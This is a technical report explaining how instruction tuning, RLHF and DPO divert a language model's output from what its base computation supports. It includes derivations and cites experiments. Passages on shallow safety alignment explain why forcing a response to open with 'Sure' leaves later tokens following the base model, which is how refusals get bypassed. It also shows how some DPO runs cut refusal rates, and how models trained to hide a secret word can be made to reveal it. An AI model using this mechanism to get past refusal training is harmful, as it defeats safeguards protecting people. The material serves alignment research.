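# How instruction tuning and refusal training can divert a language model's output from tokens its base computation supports

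## Base models, post-training and what it means for a token to be supported

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and code, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further to follow instructions, answer as an assistant and refuse some requests, which produces a tuned model. Post-training can cause the model to output a different token from one that the base model would have given a high probability, or from one that the tuned model's own internal states still support. This report calls such a change diversion. Whether the information behind the displaced token survives is an empirical question,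 and the answer depends on what counts as information and where in the network one looks.

### From a prompt to one next token

To process the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the network splits it into tokens and looks up a vector for each. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to, and that does no processing itself.

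Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, reading from the residual stream at earlier tokens and writing to that of the current one. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update as a plain sum, which in simplified notation is

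hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + Fₗ

where hₗ is the residual stream at one position after layer l, and Aₗ and Fₗ are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network. Because layers add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this kind of clearing. So the architecture allows information to persist after it has stopped mattering for the output, but it does not guarantee it.

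Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, and the prediction comes from the last position, here the word "is". After the final layer the network normalizes the vector at that position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit z. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

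pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If there are two possible tokens, with logits of 3 and 1, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If the first logit falls by 3, that token's probability drops to 27% and the other's rises to 73%, even though the second logit is unchanged. A decoding rule then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the calculation starts again.

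For the prompt about webs, the top token is "8". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a component of the residual stream in the intermediate layers of one of Anthropic's Claude models that represents "spider", a word absent from both the prompt and the output. When researchers replaced it with the component for "ant", the top token changed from "8" to "6".

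### Base models and the stages of post-training

Pretraining favours likely continuations, which need not be correct or useful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) note in *Position* that textbooks contain worked examples of mistakes, so a base model may complete a question with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong. A high probability in the base model is therefore evidence about which text tends to follow, and only indirectly about what the network could work out.

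Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on pairs of an instruction and a good response, and it computes the loss only on the response. Preference optimization uses prompts with two answers, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while other methods train a separate reward model on these comparisons and optimize the language model against it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates answers, a program checks them, for instance against the solution of a mathematics problem, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. Lambert credits SFT with format and the basis of instruction following, preference optimization with style and a smaller gain in capabilities, and reinforcement learning with verifiable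 rewards with better performance where answers can be checked.

Refusal training is defined by what it teaches and can happen at any of these stages, through example refusals, preferred answers or rewards. Even a small amount can have some effect. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, 13 of which paired a somewhat toxic or malevolent prompt with a partial or full refusal and a reason for it. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

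A tuned model usually receives its input in a chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark where each user and assistant turn begins. Chan and colleagues note that developers do not expect these markers to occur in the pretraining data. In SFT, the text after the assistant marker is always a successful response, so the marker becomes a cue for that kind of text.

The distinction between base and tuned models is not sharp. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete open pipeline: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion, an extension to longer texts, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. The Olmo 3 base model was therefore already trained on assistant-like text, and comparing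 it with its tuned versions misses any changes midtraining had already made.

### Measuring how far two models differ

The usual measure of the gap between two models' predictions is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and grows as P puts weight on tokens that Q makes improbable. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible tokens. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. The divergence of the base model from the tuned model is about 1.15, so the order of the two models matters.

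| Base model (Yes, No) | Tuned model (Yes, No) | KL(tuned‖base) | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.80 | 1.36 | changes |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.04 | stays "Yes" |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.02 | changes |

The last two rows show that KL divergence can mislead anyone using it to look for diversion. The most likely token changes in the row with the smaller divergence but not in the row with the larger one, because a small shift in probability is enough to change which token ranks first when the top tokens are nearly tied.

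### Three senses of "supported"

A token has *base support* if the base model gives it a high probability in the same context. Giving both models the same context can be difficult. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, produced gibberish when prompted in the chat template, so the comparison had to use plain-text prompts for the base model and chat prompts for the tuned one. The paper acknowledges that this mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the format. The experiments in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) had a related problem with a sentence in which the user states an opinion. The phrase "I believe the answer is" relies on the convention that "I" means the user and "you" means the model, which post-training installs. A claim about base support therefore needs to specify which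 prompt the base model received.

*Internal support* means that the tuned model's intermediate states favour the token or carry the information behind it. Researchers test for it with lenses, which translate an intermediate state into tokens, and with probes, which are small classifiers trained on such states. Taken literally, the criterion is too easy to meet. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transformer's states in theory preserve everything in its input, so the useful question is how easily the information can be extracted. The answer depends heavily on the instrument. When Lombardo and colleagues used correction maps trained for each layer, the token that the model eventually produced already ranked first at about 20% of positions from layer 1. The model's own unembedding step, applied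 directly to the same layers, recovered almost nothing until near the end. The trained maps may be supplying part of the prediction themselves. A token can also have internal support without being a suppressed answer. If a model reaches "8" by way of "spider", then "spider" is supported as an intermediate step, and nothing has diverted the output from it.

*Causal support* requires that an intervention on the model's internal states makes it produce the token. This is a stricter test, because a state can contain information that doesn't affect the current output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which the model reads a Spanish passage and a lens shows "Spanish" in its states whatever the task. If the experimenters replace "Spanish" with "French" in those states, the model names French as the language of the passage, and Victor Hugo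 instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But if the model is asked only to continue the passage, it still does so in fluent Spanish after the same replacement.

A token can have internal support without evident base support. For a word-guessing game, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, fine-tuned copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training conversations nor the prompt. In the copy whose word was "smile", a lens showed a clear peak in the probability of "smile" around layers 30 to 37 while the model wrote hints that avoided it. That peak is internal support, but the word has no evident base support, because before the first hint nothing in the conversation would lead the original model to "smile"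 rather than to any other noun.

The fine-tuning seems to have supplied both the word and the habit of withholding it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) supports this reading. The experimenters took activations at two fixed formatting tokens before each reply and kept only the regions of activation space that the fine-tuned model occupied and the original did not. In 17 of 21 fine-tuned models, the hidden word was among the top four tokens for at least one of these new regions. The original model may still represent the word elsewhere once the hints give it away. It was also chat-tuned, so both models in each comparison had been through post-training.

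This evidence leaves causal support an open question, because it comes from reading the model's states without changing them. In the closest test to an intervention, Cywiński and colleagues forced the reply to begin with a phrase such as "My secret word is". After three turns of the game, the models completed the phrase correctly in 57.5% of attempts, compared with 2% with no game beforehand. But this test changes the model's states only indirectly, by changing the text it continues.

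Developers often intend diversion. A base model trained on enough chemistry may give high probability to the next step of a dangerous synthesis, and refusal training is meant to keep the model from outputting that step. The term "diversion" is neutral, and it also covers cases where training displaces a correct and harmless answer.

### The claim under test

The claim at issue is that post-training changes a model's output but leaves its internal representation intact. Comparing next-token probabilities before and after post-training shows whether the output changed on a given prompt. Checking the representation requires comparing internal states, and the result can differ between kinds of information in the same model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports that post-training Llama-3.1-8B left the retrieval of answers essentially unchanged but amplified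 the components that carry an opinion stated by the user.

Two training runs in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also had different results. During SFT, OLMo-2-7B's failures on a recall task fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, and the accuracy of a probe for the same information rose from 0.787 to 0.953, so output and the measured representation improved together. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, a related model's recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 while the probe's accuracy showed no trend. The second run better fits the claim that training can divert output from what the model's computation supports, although the lack of a detectable trend does not prove that the information stayed constant.

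The claim comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed with LIMA. Under this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". As evidence, they showed that a little alignment data was enough for human judges to rate LIMA's answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. Laubrock (2026) infers in *Represented but misread* that, if the hypothesis is right, post-training should leave the network's internal representations largely intact and change how the model reads them out into an answer.

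Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have attacked both its evidence and its vague terms. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance on reasoning tasks kept improving with more fine-tuning examples and that suitable post-training helped models take in new knowledge. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the effect of adapting only the final projection from internal states to tokens. This was enough for safety and removing toxic language, but a gap remained in mathematics and truthfulness, and the KL divergence from the fully tuned model never reached zero.

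To make the hypothesis measurable and testable, Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate it as the claim that a pretrained model needs only a very short program to reach high performance on many hard tasks. For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems to 72.2%, while the unadapted base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. This version of the hypothesis is separate from the claim about representations, because a short program can still change a model's internal states. A prompt, for example, is a short program that changes no weights but alters the internal states at every position after it.

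## How training objectives move probability from one token to another

Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization all score a model by the probabilities it gives to text, and none includes a term for the model's internal states. But they shift probability in different ways, which determines how much of the base model's ranking of tokens survives.

The same example applies to each training objective in this section. A base model receives a harmful request that its developers want it to refuse. It assigns probabilities to four possible first tokens: 0.50 to "Sure", 0.30 to "Here", 0.15 to "First", and 0.05 to "Sorry", which opens a refusal.

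### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative log-probability of every token in the example answer:

L = −Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model, x the prompt and yₜ the answer's t-th token. At a single position the loss is −ln p for the target token, and by the softmax formula this equals ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) minus the target's logit. The derivative with respect to each logit is then

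∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other. In words, the gradient is probability minus target. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the target's logit rises and all the others fall.

With "Sorry" as the target, the gradients in the example are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and −0.95. One step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, changes the four probabilities to 0.387, 0.284, 0.165 and 0.165. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the other three tokens together lose what "Sorry" gains. "First" still rises slightly, since its logit falls much less than those of the two most likely tokens. Early in training, SFT therefore lowers the logit of the base model's most likely token the most, which narrows that token's lead over the others. After many steps, the probability of "Sorry" approaches 1 and the rest approach 0. The loss doesn't include the base model's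 probabilities, so they matter only as a starting point.

A real network can't adjust one logit by itself, because all its predictions share the same weights. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) breaks the effect of one training step on any other prediction into three factors: the gradient just described, a measure of how similarly the network treats the two contexts, and a term that accounts for normalization. The analysis assumes that these similarities stay fairly stable during training.

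Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of answers outside the training targets. Paraphrases of the target answer and the rejected answer to the same question both became more likely at first and then less likely. Training on the target raises the probability of similar text, but this effect weakens as the model fits the target better, and the downward pressure from normalization then outweighs it. Random strings of words, which resemble nothing in the data, became less likely throughout training. Good answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even when paired with the wrong question, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some of the hallucinations that appear after fine-tuning.

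### Reward training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds an explicit tie to the starting model. In the standard form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their point of departure, training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the reward for an answer, π_ref is a frozen reference model and β sets the price of moving away from it. This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Fix the prompt, add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

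r(y) − β (ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the results to sum to 1. The best possible model multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward.

In the example, we can treat each opening as a complete answer and the base model as the reference. The refusal has a reward of 1, the other openings have 0, and β is 0.2. The factor for "Sorry" is then exp(5), or about 148, which raises its weight from 0.05 to 7.42. The weights of the others still total 0.95, so Z is 8.37. Dividing by Z gives "Sorry" a probability of about 0.89 and the others 0.060, 0.036 and 0.018.

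| β | "Sure" | "Here" | "First" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.276 | 0.138 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.379 | 0.227 | 0.114 | 0.280 |
| 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.887 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.999 |

"Sorry" becomes more likely than "Sure" only if its reward advantage exceeds β ln(0.50/0.05), which here requires a β below about 0.43. If the reward advantage is too small or the penalty weight β is too large, training makes the refusal more likely without changing the top token.

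In every row, "Sure", "Here" and "First" keep their ratios of 10 to 6 to 3. Deleting "Sorry" and rescaling the rest would recover the base model's preferences among them, so this is one exact sense in which a base preference survives diversion. No token's probability falls to zero, either. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for objectives of this form, the optimum gives every option some probability if the reference does.

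The ratios stay the same only between answers that earn equal rewards. If a reward model scores answers beginning with "Here" slightly higher than those beginning with "Sure", training will change their ratio, and with a small β it will change it a lot. Rewards apply to whole answers, so the probability of a first token grows with the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might continue from it. Two openings keep their ratio only if those averages match. Finally, the reference is usually the SFT model, as Rafailov and colleagues note, so the formula preserves the ratios of a model that SFT has already altered.

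Real training may also miss the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a model's shortfall from the best attainable score equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal model. In the example with β at 0.2, the best score is 0.425 and the untrained base model scores 0.05. A model that refuses every time scores 0.401, only 0.024 below the best, even though it has erased the order of the other three tokens. Training that comes close to the best score can therefore still destroy the preference that the formula preserves. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that maximizing expected reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the KL term only opposes this push and needs careful tuning.

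### Direct preference optimization constrains only a difference

DPO starts from the same optimum and turns it around. Solved for the reward, the formula reads r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Rafailov and colleagues then adopt the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The awkward term Z is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

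L = −ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Its gradient raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a weight that shrinks as the two move apart.

This loss does not fix the probability of either answer. Suppose both start at 0.10, in the reference model and in the model under training. If the preferred answer then falls to 0.08 and the rejected one to 0.01, the ratio between them grows from 1 to 8. With β at 0.1, the loss improves from 0.693 to 0.595, although the preferred answer has become less likely. The remaining 0.11 has moved to other answers that are not in the preference data. If the preferred answer had instead risen to 0.16 and the rejected one had fallen to 0.02, the ratio would also be 8 and the loss would be the same. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based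 Language Model Alignment*, identify this as a weakness of the whole family of methods, which specify good behaviour only through the difference between two answers and leave each one underspecified.

The probability of the preferred answer often falls during successful training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They class it as benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and as catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

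In their simplest experiments, Razin and colleagues trained models to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. In other cases the shift was harmless. For example, when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but the gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

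With single-token answers, DPO shifts the logits of tokens other than the two answers because all the logits depend on shared parameters. The DPO update moves the network's final vector along the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix, the preferred token's minus the rejected token's. Every other token's logit rises or falls according to how well its own row aligns with that difference. If training could set each logit separately, the gradients for the two answers would cancel everywhere except at those two tokens, and DPO would only raise the preferred token's logit and lower the rejected token's.

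An invented two-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Let the first coordinate stand for agreement and the second for emphasis, and put "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1). Moving the final vector by that amount lowers the logit of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but less likely relative to "Yes".

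For longer answers, the similarity of the network's hidden vectors matters as well. Razin and colleagues derive a score for it by treating those vectors as freely adjustable, which real ones are not:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the final hidden vectors over the preferred and the rejected answer. Despite the simplification, the score predicted the outcome well. In tests on subsets of 512 training pairs, a higher score went with a larger fall in the preferred answers every time, while the number of edits separating the two answers predicted almost nothing.

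The effect can cause refusal training to make a model refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, labelled refusals as preferable, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal over a similar one. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose less.

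### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland attribute the same symptom to the downward push on the rejected answer. After the first word where the two answers differ, the model predicts the rest of each answer in a different context, so the downward push on a rejected token is no longer paired with an upward push on a chosen token in the same context. The downward push is the SFT gradient with its sign reversed, so it lowers the rejected token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

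The running example shows the result of a single step of size 1 against an unlikely token and against a likely one.

| | "Sure" | "Here" | "First" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| After a step against "Sorry" | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 |
| After a step against "Sure" | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 |

A training step that penalizes the likely token "Sure" raises the probability of all the others. Penalizing "Sorry", already the least likely token, raises only the probability of "Sure". "Here" and "First" become less probable even though their logits rise, because the logit of "Sure" rises more. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For simple classifiers, they prove that the rejected option always loses probability and that the most probable of the other options always gains it. Other unlikely options usually lose probability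 too, and the effect tends to be stronger when the rejected option is improbable or the distribution already has a sharp peak.

In one set of experiments with DPO, nearly every tracked answer became less likely, including paraphrases of the preferred one. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the sequence of tokens the model ranked first at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than SFT had raised that of its own targets. DPO can therefore strengthen a token that the model already favoured instead of diverting output from it, even when that token belongs to neither answer in the pair.

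This account suggests a remedy that seems counterintuitive. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would later lower the probability of answers that were already likely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

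Low initial probability can't be the whole explanation, because refusals still collapsed when Razin and colleagues used answers that the models had just written themselves, which were not improbable at the start. The two accounts are still compatible. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DPO keeps making the rejected answer less likely during training, so the squeeze grows over time whatever that answer's initial probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also lists the initial SFT model, limited capacity and interference between training examples as proposed causes. The single-prompt experiments show that displacement doesn't need interference, though interference may well make it worse. The same review connects displacement with the losses in mathematics and reasoning that several groups have observed after DPO. Few answers to such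 problems are correct, so probability that leaves the preferred answer is likely to go to a wrong one.

Work from 2026 mostly confirms the effect and narrows down its source. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found severe displacement for a significant share of preferred answers after one pass of DPO on 92,900 examples from a summarization dataset, and limited it by altering the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the fall in an answer's likelihood to a few outlier tokens, so the average can be low even when many tokens barely moved. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where the push against rejected answers grows fastest. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens that push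 once a rejected answer is unlikely, which reduced squeezing across several models and datasets.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the part of DPO that raises the probability of preferred responses from the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. It found that the upward part accounts for most of DPO's effect on prompts like those in training. Late in training, the downward part shaped behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. This may be one reason that DPO generalizes better than SFT, so removing the downward part altogether might weaken generalization.

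### Why the signal concentrates on the opening tokens

Safety training changes the first few tokens of an answer much more than the later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the gradient. In the example refusal, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 before training, so the SFT gradient on its logit is −0.95. If the answer has already begun "Sorry, I can't help with" and the model gives the next word a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that word's logit is −0.01. The base model already predicts how a refusal continues, so training has little left to change after the opening.

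This property, called autoregressive consistency, is a strong formal assumption. It requires that for any ε, however small, there is a position after which the base model gives every next token of the training answer a probability above 1 − ε, whether that answer refuses or complies. Under this assumption, the gradient of the output probabilities at late positions with respect to the weights is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the logits respond to the weights. The late terms of the SFT and DPO losses therefore also have small gradients. By induction, the model's late-position probabilities stay close to their starting values over a fixed number of training steps, provided that the learning rate is small enough and the relevant derivatives stay bounded.

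Measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability the models gave to the next token rose steeply over the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They regard that as high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable, and present it as a soft analogue of the assumption. But if ε is 0.5, the bound C√(2ε) equals C, and the theorem no longer implies any suppression. A target token with probability 0.5 still produces a gradient of −0.5 on its logit, so the evidence supports a training signal that weakens after the first few positions but does not vanish.

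Reward training produces a similar result in a different way. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) covers training with a penalty on the expected harm of an answer and a KL penalty. The gradient at each position equals the covariance between the expected harm after that token and the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely. Once the earlier tokens have determined whether the answer is harmful, the next token does not change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero.

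If the reward in the KL-regularized objective depends only on the first *k* tokens, then exp(r/β) is the same for every continuation of a given *k*-token opening. This factor cancels once the opening is fixed, so the optimal model continues exactly as the reference model would. In the running example, the tuned model starts its answer with "Sure" only 6% of the time. But if the first token alone determines the reward and someone forces the answer to start with "Sure", the rest of the answer follows the reference model's distribution.

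Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however good the optimization. This holds only to the extent that early tokens determine whether a response is harmful. An answer can open harmlessly and become dangerous in its third paragraph, in which case the later tokens would receive a training signal. Young's estimate of the final KL divergence at each position also assumes weak training pressure and separate parameters for each position. Real transformers use the same weights at every position, so an update driven by the first token can change the model's predictions for the fiftieth.

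Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose a different cause in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that gradients weaken along the longer chains of dependency behind later tokens, so training stops before it has finished changing those tokens' probabilities. They treat "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does, as a sign of this incomplete learning. Most of these tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words. The measure is hard to interpret because a token that training has successfully suppressed also meets the definition. The comparison also pairs the base model of Llama 3.1 with the tuned model of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from separate pretraining.

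Each explanation implies that changing what a model does after a harmful answer has begun requires training on examples of that situation, because ordinary refusal examples include none.

### From output probabilities to internal states

All the losses above depend on the internal states only through the logits, so two sets of weights that produce the same logits on the training data have the same loss, even if their internal states differ. In the KL-regularized example, training has to raise the logit of "Sorry" by 5 relative to the others, and the loss is the same whichever internal changes produce that increase.

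Training on an output loss can leave a model's representations unchanged if the base model's final vector already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that vector has a large component along some direction for harmful requests and almost none for harmless ones. Adding a multiple of that direction to the unembedding row for "Sorry" would then produce the refusals without changing any earlier layer. This fits the finding that adapting only the final projection was enough for safety. But if the final vector doesn't distinguish the two kinds of request, no change to that row can make the model refuse one and answer the other, so the loss can fall only if earlier computation changes too.

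Gradient descent may also change the model's internal representations. The error at the output, which is each token's probability minus its target, passes back through the unembedding matrix to the final vector and from there to the weights of every layer that the developers have not frozen. This happens even when the loss covers only a few tokens. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) applies a refusal objective to only 50 tokens of the vocabulary, but the gradient from those 50 logits still runs back through the layers below. A KL penalty does not protect internal states either, because it compares only output distributions.

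There is evidence that post-training changes a model's lower layers. *Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement* reports that during DPO, semantically complex examples mainly drive updates in the lower layers, while uncertainty about which answer is better affects the upper ones. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT and DPO change the overall geometry of a model's representations, which suggests that post-training affects more than the final step. Neither result shows that training has erased the information behind a displaced answer, because the answer can be as easy to recover after a change in geometry as before it.

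## Which output tokens change between a base model and its tuned version

The training losses permit many outcomes, so identifying the tokens that post-training displaced requires comparing the two models' predictions directly. The standard method is to take an answer from the tuned model and check, at each position, whether the base model would have chosen the same token. For early open chat models, the tokens matched at almost four in five positions. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the base model predicts each token from a context that includes the tuned model's earlier words.

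### Ranking the tuned model's tokens under the base model

The method comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The tuned model first answers a question by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. At each position, the base model then receives the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The base rank of the tuned model's token is its place when these tokens are ordered from most to least probable. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if 2 or 3, and shifted if 4 or more.

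Here is an invented case, in which a user asks which planet is the largest:

| Answer so far | Tuned model's next token | Base model's top tokens | Base rank | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "Great" | "Jupiter", "The", "It" | 40 | shifted |
| Great | "question" | "question", "!", "job" | 1 | unshifted |
| Great question! | "The" | "Jupiter", "The", "It" | 2 | marginal |
| Great question! The largest planet is | "Jupiter" | "Jupiter", "Saturn", "the" | 1 | unshifted |

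Post-training changed the opening from "Jupiter" to "Great", but the base and tuned models agree on the planet when the sentence reaches its name. The tuned model also replaces the base model's top token at marginal positions, so counting only shifted positions underestimates how often the top token changes. The method uses only rank, so it treats a token with base rank 2 the same whether its base probability is 0.45 or 0.01.

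Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 questions. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. Shifted positions were similarly rare for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-Instruct, two models tuned by SFT alone. Most of the informative words were at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, these included "Chihuahua" and its weight and length figures. The shifted tokens were mainly greetings, connectives and list markers, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", and words that open refusals and disclaimers, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

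Shifts were also more common near the start of an answer. As the answer went on, the KL divergence between the models fell and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose, approaching 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth token, the average rank of the tuned model's token in the base model's predictions was below 5. Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

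### Refusals differ most in their first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from another model and computed the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model at each token of those answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, which is consistent with a training signal that is strongest where a refusal begins.

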